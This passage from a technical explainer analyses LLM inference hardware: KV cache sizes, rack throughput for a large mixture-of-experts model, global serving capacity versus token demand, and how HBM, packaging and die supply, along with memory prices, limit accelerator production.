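As in the earlier Llama 3 8B example, computing speed usually limits prefill, which processes many tokens at once, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode, which processes one at a time. Batching, or processing many users' requests together, lets the chip read the parameters once for the whole group, but it must still read each user's cache separately. Llama 3.1 405B performs only 16 operations per byte of cache read, however many users there are, far below the 295 at which an H100's computing speed becomes the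 limit.

The two stages also cause different delays for the user. A long input postpones the first token, and a long answer takes longer to finish. Ma and Patterson point out that reasoning models cause both delays, because they write a long series of intermediate thoughts before the first token the user sees.

### The size of the KV cache

The memory needed for one conversation is

KV cache = tokens × layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

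In ordinary attention, each layer stores 2 × key-value heads × numbers per head, where the 2 is for one key and one value.

| | Example model | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 126 |
| Numbers stored per layer for each token | 576 | 2,048 |
| Bytes per number | 1 | 2 |
| KV cache per token | 35 KB | 516 KB |
| KV cache for 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 66 GB |

Llama needs almost 15 times as much memory per token. A factor of 2 comes from the number format, another factor of 2 from the number of layers, and the remaining factor of 3.6 from the design of attention.

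Each layer of Llama has 128 attention heads. Every head has its own queries, but groups of 16 heads share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. For each token, a layer therefore stores 8 × 128 numbers for the keys and as many for the values. If every head had its own keys and values, the cache would be 16 times larger, and a text of 128,000 tokens would need more than 1 TB.

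The example model uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed. In each layer, it stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per token instead of separate keys and values, and all 64 heads can reconstruct their own keys and values from that list. Another 64 numbers record the token's position. To avoid reconstructing everything at each step of decode, the software merges the reconstruction into neighbouring multiplications and compares tokens in compressed form. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this takes three to four times as much arithmetic as ordinary attention. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile in decode because the arithmetic units are often idle.

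The difference determines how many users can share a machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, has 13.4 TB of HBM in total. With the example model's parameters stored at 4 bits, the rack can also hold about 2,900 conversations of 128,000 tokens each. With Llama's parameters and cache at 16 bits, it can hold about 190 conversations of that length.

### How fast one rack can serve the example model

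Epoch AI calculated how many tokens such a rack can produce with Kimi K2.6, a later version of the example model with the same number of parameters. It assumed that each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The rack has 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 720 quadrillion FLOP/s of 4-bit compute.

For every step of decode, the rack reads the 500 GB of parameters, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. A single user's token needs only a few of the experts, but with more than about 100 users, almost every expert is in use. The rack also reads about 0.3 GB of KV cache per user. For 1,000 output tokens and a batch of B users, the times are:

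| Stage | Time for arithmetic | Time for moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 ms × B | 0.9 ms |
| Decode | 0.5 ms × B | 868 ms + 0.5 ms × B |

Software can fill the idle arithmetic units during decode with pieces of other users' prefill, a technique known as chunked prefill. The two kinds of work then run side by side, and the larger total sets the pace. They are equal when

1.5 × B = 869 + 0.5 × B

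which gives a batch of about 870 users. With fewer users, the rack spends much of its time reading parameters, and adding users increases its output at little cost. With more, computing is the limit, so each additional user only slows down the others. The rack's output levels off at about 670,000 tokens per second.

The crossover is approximate. Epoch AI's formula for decode gives about 0.3 ms of arithmetic per user, but its combined calculation uses 0.5 ms. Using 0.3 ms raises the crossover to nearly 1,100 users. The crossover also depends on input length. Epoch AI puts it at only 130 users for inputs of 25,000 tokens, because each request requires much more prefill and the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the length.

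Real systems are slower than this calculation implies. *Efficient LLM Inference* adds another limit to computing speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity: the time that chips spend synchronizing with one another (*Efficient LLM Inference*, 2025). Epoch AI corrected for such losses with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 from InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis. The best fit had three parts:

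- The chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed.
- They reach 30% of their peak memory bandwidth.
- Each decode step takes an extra 5 milliseconds.

The extra delay is almost six times the time it takes to read all the parameters. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time spent moving data between chips.

The correction lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The higher figure already included another technique for speeding up decode. For the measured runs, the uncorrected model's estimates had been five times too optimistic on average, though less so at high output. The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because even the largest runs used much less than a full rack.

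### World capacity and demand

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, by Epoch AI's estimate. Together they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The table shows what they could produce if all of them served Kimi K2.6 and every user received at least 35 tokens per second. The last column adds the input tokens the racks would have to process.

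| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, mostly because the number of input tokens per output token rises from 8 to 128. The total number of tokens falls less than threefold.

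At 128,000 tokens, prefill accounts for nearly all of the limit on output speed. By Epoch AI's formulas, prefill for one such request would take a rack about 57 milliseconds at its peak arithmetic speed. At 65% efficiency, each rack could therefore produce about 11,000 output tokens per second, and all 48,000 racks together about 0.5 billion.

Demand is harder to estimate. Google has said it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second, a figure that probably includes input tokens. The research group Exponential View puts the total for all providers at about 5 billion per second. Both figures have been growing roughly tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects the capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year.

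Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens heavy users would need. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. If the world's roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily matched these rates, they would need between 200 million output tokens per second (at Meta's average) and 4 billion (at Apple's limit).

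From this, Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for coding agents that work with long texts. The upper demand estimate of 4 billion is eight times the capacity of 0.5 billion at 128,000 tokens. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the demand estimate assumes 25 input tokens per output token and the capacity estimate assumes 128. At 128 input tokens per output token, Meta's total would imply only about 180,000 output tokens per employee per day, and all engineers together would need about 30 million per second, well within capacity.

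If Exponential View's total of 5 billion tokens includes input, it would use only 3% to 8% of the capacity in the last column of the table. At the growth rates above, demand would then take two to three years to catch up. The real margin is probably smaller, because companies also use these chips for training and research and need spare capacity for busy hours. Anthropic has already lowered its users' quotas at peak times, but other companies may still have spare chips.

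The largest unknown is the size of the models behind today's demand. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5's output as Moonshot AI does for Kimi K2.6's, and Epoch AI infers that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. If most users wanted a model with several times as many active parameters, the racks could serve far fewer tokens. But small models keep improving and may become able to do work that now needs a large one. Prices and typical text lengths have changed too much for past growth in tokens to be a reliable guide to future growth.

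### Reading less memory for each token

Batching is the most effective way to save bandwidth, but users have to wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results that MLCommons published for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. With five requests at a time, each user received 161 tokens per second, and 90% of requests got their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests at a time, total output was 61 times higher, but 90% of requests waited up to 9.2 seconds for their first token, and each user received only 32 tokens per second. That is slightly below the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI uses as its standard for usable speed.

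Quantization doesn't make users wait, and it can be applied to the cache as well as the parameters. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the time to read it and doubles the number of conversations that fit in memory. Developers still have to check that the rounding doesn't make the answers worse.

Compressed attention, like the example model's, shrinks the cache. Sparse attention leaves it at full size but reads only the parts that seem relevant to the new token. If the model picked 2,000 out of 128,000 earlier tokens, it would read 70 MB per step, plus any data used to select them, instead of 4.5 GB. The rest must stay in memory because the model may need it for a later token, so sparse attention alone saves memory bandwidth but not capacity.

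Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one reading of the parameters. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it does with input. The large model accepts the drafted tokens that come before the first one that differs from what it would have generated. Some large models have built-in components that do the drafting instead.

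Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decode output at a given batch size but raises overall output only 1.6- to 2-fold, because prefill doesn't get faster. It stops helping once computing is the limit, because checking a draft uses arithmetic that could serve other users.

### Separate chips for prefill

Operators can also run prefill and decode on different chips. Prefill chips need fast arithmetic, while decode chips need memory bandwidth and room for many caches. Separating them also prevents one user's long document from delaying everyone else's answers. The prefill chips must then send the cache to the decode chips. Over a 50 GB/s connection, sending the cache for 128,000 tokens takes 0.09 seconds with the example model and 1.3 seconds with Llama 3.1 405B.

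More memory can improve performance per dollar by more than a chip's speed would suggest. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two racks with the same memory bandwidth. The GB300 has 50% more arithmetic speed and about 50% more memory, and costs 20% more per hour. The extra speed alone should improve performance per dollar by at most 25%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the measured improvement reached 131%. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the larger memory, which had room for an efficient arrangement of separate prefill and decode groups that did not fit in the GB200. The typical gain is probably smaller, because the 131% was measured in the most favourable setting.

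### Keeping the cache between requests

A coding agent works in many short steps, such as reading a file, running a test and deciding what to do next. Each step is a new request that repeats nearly all the text of the previous one, so the chips can skip most of prefill if they still have the cache. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that such work now dominates the traffic of commercial services. In the coding sessions behind their benchmark, the cache already held more than 95% of the input.

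In the example, if 95% of the 128,000-token input is already in the cache, prefill takes a rack about 5 milliseconds at peak arithmetic speed instead of 57. Writing 1,000 tokens adds 3 milliseconds of arithmetic and almost 8 milliseconds of reading the cache. At the efficiencies Epoch AI measured, the arithmetic takes 12 milliseconds and the reading 26, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit instead of computing. A rack could then write roughly 28,000 tokens per second even without speculative decoding, compared with the roughly 10,000 that Epoch AI's total implies. Epoch AI's estimate for long texts is therefore probably too low for agents.

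HBM cannot hold the caches of all the agents that are waiting for a test to finish or a person to reply. If the software deletes a cache to make room, the chips have to recalculate it later. WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a GPU can therefore be fully busy while repeating old work. WEKA sells storage for such caches, but the calculation supports its point. Recomputing the cache for 128,000 tokens takes about six seconds of one GPU's time. Fetching that 4.5 GB cache takes 0.07 seconds from server DRAM over a 64 GB/s connection, or just over a second from a flash card, and the GPU can serve other users meanwhile.

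Two terabytes of DRAM can hold about 440 such caches, and a 4 TB flash card about 900. Llama 3.1 405B's caches are 15 times larger, so the flash card could hold only about 60 of them and would need 16 seconds to deliver each one. Smaller caches therefore also make slower memory more useful.

### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips beside the processor, in the same way as HBM stacks DRAM. SanDisk first proposed it and SK Hynix later joined the development. Ma and Patterson consider it one of the most promising directions for inference hardware and give approximate figures:

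| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per stack | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | Under 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Delay before data arrives | Microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Number of times it can be rewritten | Low | High |

At 4 bits, the example model would fit in one flash stack instead of 11 HBM stacks. With a single user, the chip would read the 16 GB of active parameters in 10 milliseconds, fast enough for about 100 tokens per second.

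The advantage of flash shrinks when the model serves many users at once. Almost every expert is then in use, so each step requires reading all 500 GB, and 35 steps per second requires 17.5 TB/s of bandwidth. That takes 11 flash stacks, the same as the number of HBM stacks needed to hold the parameters. If speculative decoding produced three tokens per step, four flash stacks would be enough. High-bandwidth flash is therefore better suited to serving very large models to a few users at a time than to many.

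Flash also can't replace HBM for the KV cache of active conversations. At 400,000 output tokens per second, with eight input tokens for each output token, a rack writes about 126 GB of cache every second. With one flash stack per GPU, the rack would overwrite all its flash every five minutes. Ordinary server flash lasts for a few thousand rewrites, so at that rate it would wear out within weeks. Ma and Patterson suggest using flash for parameters and for reference material that rarely changes, such as a company's code or a library of research papers.

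Their figures describe a proposed design. Software would have to request data early enough to hide the longer delay and in blocks large enough to use the full bandwidth. Nobody yet knows the best ratio of flash to DRAM, or how far manufacturers can ease the limits on rewriting flash. A test of a large model on working hardware, with many users and unpredictable routing between experts, would be much stronger evidence than the table.

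Ma and Patterson also propose moving the arithmetic closer to the memory. One version puts simple processors into the base of an HBM stack. The bandwidth stays the same, but the power falls to between a third and a half because the data travels a shorter distance. More radical designs stack memory directly on the processor for higher bandwidth, but are hard to cool. Running the processor more slowly could reduce the heat and would slow decode only slightly.

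A fourth proposal is to design networks for short delays instead of high bandwidth, because decode sends many small messages between chips. Judging by Epoch AI's figure of 5 milliseconds per step, shorter delays could matter as much as faster memory, at least for small batches.

### Measuring growth in inference capacity

Li (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Epoch AI's figure for the growth of agentic inference capacity is based on this index. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, each request in the test case has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, and the index estimates how many such requests a chip can handle at once.

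By this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, although it has only about twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. The example model shows how these differences can add up, since its parameters at 4 bits fill 44% of the memory in a server with eight H200s but only 2% of the memory in a GB300 rack. That leaves room for about 8 caches of 262,000 tokens per GPU in the server and about 30 per GPU in the rack.

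An eightfold advantage may be too low in some cases. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack served up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200s in a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, though this is a vendor's best case, with one model and one speed requirement. However, Epoch AI's own check with Kimi K3 found that GB300s reached only about half of the predicted output. The index describes what the hardware could do with good software, so it is more reliable for comparing chips than for predicting tokens per second.

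In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to estimates of chip sales. Li estimated that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 73% of the capacity for agents but half of the computing capacity.

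Epoch AI's May estimate of 3.4-fold growth differs from this because it is for a different kind of work. It assumes that chips process every input from scratch, so computing speed sets the long-term limit. The index assumes that nearly all the input is in the cache, which makes memory and the links between chips more important. The May article already put growth in memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold a year, faster than growth in computing.

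The 4.6-fold growth also includes an unusually large step between chip generations. Replacing an H200 with a GB300 multiplies capacity by eight, while going from a GB300 to Vera Rubin multiplies it by only about 2.2. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. Since the capacity sold grew more slowly than total installed capacity, growth in the total should slow towards 3.3-fold unless sales growth speeds up again.

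Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold by the newer measure, well below the May figure of 3.4-fold. A slowdown probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. In its later sales data, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The newer measure also covers only 8-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the gain from Blackwell's faster 4-bit format.

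For a forecast, it is safer to assume that capacity grows about 2.6-fold a year for requests that consist mostly of new text, and about 3.3-fold for agents that reuse most of their input. Neither rate includes software improvements. The Decoder reports Nvidia's claim that software changes alone doubled its benchmark results on the same hardware. Even if software doubled capacity every year, total capacity would grow about five- to sevenfold a year, less than the tenfold growth in tokens that Google and Exponential View recorded.

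## Checking the need against what factories can make

Every accelerator combines processor dies, which do the arithmetic, with HBM and a package that joins them. Separate production lines make each of these inputs, and a shortage of any one limits how many accelerators can be finished. Dividing the yearly supply of each input by the amount one accelerator uses gives the number of accelerators that input allows. The scarcest input gives the smallest number, which is how many accelerators the world can make in a year.

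### Who makes the inputs

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the dies for nearly all leading AI chips. It forms them on silicon wafers 300 mm across and cuts them apart. Current accelerators use its 5 nm or 3 nm process, where a smaller number means a newer generation. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for these two generations.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. SK Hynix had 58% of the market in the first quarter of 2026 and the other two had 21% each, according to Counterpoint Research figures quoted by 张 (2026) in *“存储紧张看不到头”，美光科技高管释放存储短缺强信号*. Samsung's share rose to 33% in the second quarter.

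TSMC also does most of the packaging, using a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). CoWoS places the dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon containing the thousands of data wires that connect them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that conventional packaging cannot fit wires this close together.

### Working through one chip

Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300 rack, has 288 GB of HBM and two dies of roughly 800 mm² each. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI estimates that 50–85% of advanced dies work, and at 70% a wafer supplies enough working dies for 21 chips. The package is much larger because it holds both dies and eight HBM stacks, so only about 16 packages fit on a packaging wafer.

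The cost of the memory has to be estimated from another chip, the H200, which has 141 GB of HBM. Epoch AI puts the cost of the H200's components at $3,480. If HBM accounts for 60% of that, as it did for AI chips overall in 2025, HBM costs about $15 per gigabyte, or $4,300 for a B300. The table also assumes that 5% of packages fail, which wastes the dies and memory inside them.

| Input | World supply in 2025 | Amount used | B300s it could supply |
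|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2.4 million wafers at 5 nm | One wafer for 20 chips | 48 million |
| Packaging | 640,000 CoWoS wafers | One wafer for 15 chips | 10 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | $4,500 per chip | 8 million |

By this estimate, HBM was the scarcest input, but only narrowly. If it cost $12 per gigabyte instead of $15, there would have been enough for almost 10 million chips, the same as for packaging. Dies were so much more plentiful than either that an error of this size would not change their ranking. Relieving a single shortage can help very little. Twice as much HBM would have allowed only about a quarter more B300s before packaging ran out.

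### The shortage moved from packaging to memory

Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for every major chip from the four largest designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It estimates the number of chips sold from company revenue, adds chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet sold, and multiplies the total by the inputs each chip needs. Factories use up those inputs before the sale, so Epoch AI dates packaging and HBM eight weeks before the sale and dies ten weeks before. It then compares the result with its estimate of world supply.

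| Share of world supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC nearly doubled its capacity during 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000. HBM supply tightened partly because newer chips carry more of it; a B300 has 3.6 times as much as an H100. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year, while the whole HBM market doubled.

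Some of the rise in the four designers' share also came from the loss of Chinese buyers rather than from the designers' own growing needs. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before US export controls cut off such sales.

Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of both packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced dies. In its more detailed quarterly data, the shares are about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10% for dies. Different estimates of packaging supply can explain most of the disagreement, since one analysis assumes 580,000 to 625,000 wafers and the other implies about 640,000.

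The designers' spending on components rose from $22.0 billion in 2024 to $52.1 billion in 2025. Spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, or from 55% of the total to 60%. HBM's share rose more when measured by quarter, from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

### How far to trust the estimates

Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI has to infer how many of each chip they sold. It also infers yields and what companies hold in inventory. It gives each uncertain input a range and runs the calculation many times with random values from those ranges. In about 5% of the runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced.

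Some outside checks support Epoch AI's figures. Export controls left Nvidia with $1.9 billion of H20 chips it couldn't sell. At Epoch AI's component costs, that amounts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers are also close to SemiAnalysis's, at 4–13% higher.

AI's shares of HBM and die output are weaker evidence of a shortage than they look. AI chip designers would buy nearly all HBM even in a glut, because hardly anyone else uses it. Phone and computer makers use most dies, so TSMC's lines can be full while AI takes only a tenth of the output. Better evidence of an HBM shortage is that all three makers had effectively sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines in them.

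Measuring HBM supply in dollars is also misleading when prices change quickly. If the price doubles, supply appears to double even if factories make no more stacks. Forecasts for 2026 and later need to measure supply in gigabytes.

### How HBM crowds out other memory

Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM on the same kind of wafer, in factories that can switch between them. A gigabyte of HBM needs more wafer area because vertical connections take up space on each die, and one faulty die can spoil a whole stack. HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年*, a Hong Kong news report, says it needs more than three times as much. The report isn't a strong source, since it also says SK Hynix is sold out until 2029, which is more than the company itself has announced. But it is not in dispute that HBM needs more wafer area per gigabyte, and TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) finds that HBM production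 is shrinking the supply of ordinary DRAM.

If making each terabyte of HBM displaces three terabytes of ordinary DRAM, the 20.7 TB of HBM in a single GB300 rack displaces about 62 TB, enough for almost a thousand 64 GB server modules.

AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, so cloud companies compete for what remains. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), manufacturers are shifting wafers from server modules to HBM and SOCAMM, a module of low-power DRAM for AI servers. Robots' onboard computers also use low-power DRAM. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, expects the supply of server modules to grow by only 15–20% in 2027, much more slowly than shipments of server processors.

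The shortage then pushed up the price of HBM itself. In late 2025 TrendForce predicted that server DRAM would soon become more profitable than HBM3e. I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* says makers would then probably move wafers back to DRAM or charge more for HBM. By 2026 they could use that choice as a threat. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* reports that if a customer rejects a maker's HBM price, the maker can produce DRAM instead.

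Flash also became scarce, because longer texts and larger KV caches raised demand for server SSDs as well as DRAM, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* reports that TrendForce had forecast a 55–60% rise in flash prices for the first quarter of 2026.

### What memory costs

Large customers buy memory at contract prices, which they renegotiate every quarter or so. The price of a common 2 GB DDR5 chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from about $4 to $24 per gigabyte, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, a Turkish report citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*. The chips for the 2 TB of DRAM in each of Moonshot AI's servers would have gone from roughly $9,000 to $48,000, so moving optimizer state into DRAM is no longer a cheap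 way to save HBM.

DRAM price increases are getting smaller. IT之家 gives TrendForce's figures for the second and third quarters of 2026, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast from November.

| Quarter | Change in the price of ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | About +80% |
| Q3 2026 | About +40% |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% |
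| Q1 2027 | +5–10% |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0–5% each |

If these forecasts hold, prices will end 2027 between 8% and 31% above their level at the end of 2026. The largest increases overstate what the average customer paid. According to the Taiwanese news report *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* from 聯合新聞網, total DRAM revenue grew by only 24.5% in the third quarter, and nearly half of purchases now fall under long-term agreements with a maximum price.

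HBM contracts lag behind, so the largest increases in HBM prices may still be ahead. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that HBM was selling at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by about 121% in 2027. It gives a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, enough HBM to hold the example model at 4 bits per parameter would cost $12,000 to $22,000.

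Flash, by contrast, may get cheaper. Contract prices were heading for a rise of 15–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). But by November TrendForce expected them to start falling in early 2027, because supply was growing quickly and consumers were buying less. Lower prices would make it cheaper to keep idle KV caches on SSDs.

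TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory (DRAM and flash) will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by half. Spending on everything else would then fall by about 9%, which is hard to reconcile with the number of data centers under construction. TrendForce also made the estimate in August, before its outlook for memory prices weakened. But even if memory's share rises less than estimated, AI spending would still grow faster than the amount of AI hardware it buys.

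### How long the shortage could last

All three makers expect the memory shortage to continue. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that Samsung expects a worse shortage in 2027 than in 2026 and no relief before the end of 2028. Samsung's HBM4 for 2027 is already fully booked, according to TecnoAndroid's *Samsung avverte*. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last through 2030. Micron's chief executive said in November that supply would be tighter in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

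These companies profit when customers fear running out, so their contracts are better evidence than their forecasts. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Samsung is putting 60–70% of its capacity into such deals. Micron has sold 75% of its 2027 output and signed 26 agreements that include $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments.

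A contract shows that the buyer expects a shortage too, though the buyer and seller could both be wrong. Investors are less convinced. SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between mid-2026 and late October, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow.

TrendForce had become more cautious by late November. According to 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, its main scenario is that DRAM prices will level off in the second half of 2027 and fall throughout 2028. In its pessimistic scenario, they start falling in the last quarter of 2027. Its reasons for caution include lower orders from Chinese cloud companies, new US export rules, limits on electricity, and the possibility that Nvidia will lend less to the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips.

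The industry's history is also a reason to doubt that a shortage will last until 2030. DRAM makers have repeatedly used the profits from a boom to build too many factories. TechInsights expects the three largest to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, which could pay for many new factories.

However, new factories take three to five years from the start of construction to mass production, according to HK01. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, adds that increasingly complex manufacturing slows new capacity even when investment rises. The TSMC dates below come from a transcript of its October 2026 earnings call that 张 published in *台积电法说会*, and the SK Hynix dates come from 张's report on Micron.

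| Factory | Product | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X | HBM4 | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first phase | Memory | Start of production in 2027 |
| TSMC Tainan | 3 nm dies | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, second factory | 3 nm dies | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Tainan, additional factory | 3 nm dies | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC Japan, second factory | 3 nm dies | 2028 |

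Production starts small, and HK01 expects large volumes from Yongin in 2028 at the earliest. That timing fits TrendForce's view that prices will fall in 2028 better than it fits SK Hynix's talk of 2030. A forecast for 2027 can therefore treat memory supply as nearly fixed, because any factory that could add much to it is already under construction.

### From world supply to one training run

The world supply of accelerators is far larger than any single training run has needed. If a B300 matches the B200's 16-bit speed, training the example model in 60 days would take about 640 B300s. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would have taken about 64,000, or 0.8% of the 8 million B300s that the 2025 HBM supply could have equipped.

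A developer gets only part of the world's chips, and needs many of those for research and for serving users. Suppose it controls a tenth of the 8 million and uses half of them for one run. Training on 390,000 B300s for 100 days at 40% utilization would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A component shortage would make such a run more expensive and leave the developer with fewer chips for everything else, but it would not prevent the run.

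Putting those chips to work together is harder. At about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, they would draw nearly 0.8 gigawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta's restart test used 98,000 H100s spread over four buildings, with the computing power of about 43,000 B300s. So the size of a site, or the links between sites, is more likely to limit the largest run than the world's output of chips is.

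Output is also growing quickly. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Total bandwidth has reached 68 to 75 million TB/s, equivalent to about 9 million B200s. These estimates cover all shipped chips, some of which may still lack a building or a power connection.

### Is memory the binding limit?

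Market conditions in late 2025 and 2026 fit the claim well. AI designers were using nearly all the HBM, buyers were paying in advance, and the price of ordinary DRAM had risen more than fivefold. No other input shows all three signs.

The same supply of memory could still support more chips if each chip used less. IT之家 reports that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its coming Rubin Ultra. Each GPU would have a third less memory, so the same amount of DRAM would be enough for 50% more GPUs. Total computing speed would rise by half, and so would total bandwidth, because the number of data lines depends on the number of stacks, not their height. Total memory capacity would stay the same. This suits training, where capacity is rarely the limit, better than serving long conversations. The memory would also cost 10–20% more per gigabit, because each stack needs its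 own base die.

Those extra GPUs would need 50% more dies and packaging, and there is little spare packaging capacity. TSMC's capacity will reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures. If capacity grows steadily and the four designers take all of it, they could package at most about 1.8 times as many chips of the same size as in 2025. For computing power to grow faster than that, each package has to provide more of it. In July 2026 TSMC still described packaging as in short supply, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

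Dies could become scarce next. The four designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, many of them at 5 nm, but Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to 3 nm. If all of those wafers had been 3 nm, they would have taken up 28% of that year's world supply, and twice as many would have taken up more than half. The designers also compete for this supply with Apple, which probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. Epoch AI calls dies a softer constraint because AI companies can outbid phone makers for a while, but as their share grows, less capacity remains for them to win from others. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, yet it is now building more 3 nm factories and converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which supports the view that dies could become scarce.

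TSMC said in January 2026 that its wafers were a tighter limit on AI than electricity, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The company benefits from seeming indispensable, but it would also be left with idle factories if its customers could not power their chips. It has sent staff to check construction and power supply at US data centers, and said in October that the results were good. This is some evidence that electricity was not holding back chip orders in 2026, but it is only weak evidence about 2028, when the newest factories should be producing in volume.

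An electricity shortage could end the memory shortage by reducing demand. If developers cannot connect new data centers to the grid, they will buy fewer servers, and DRAM prices will fall before supply reaches the amount they had planned to buy. Falling memory prices in 2028 would therefore not be enough to show that AI hardware had become easier to expand. A forecaster would also have to check whether chips were going into service as fast as factories shipped them.

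## Forecasting how large training runs can become

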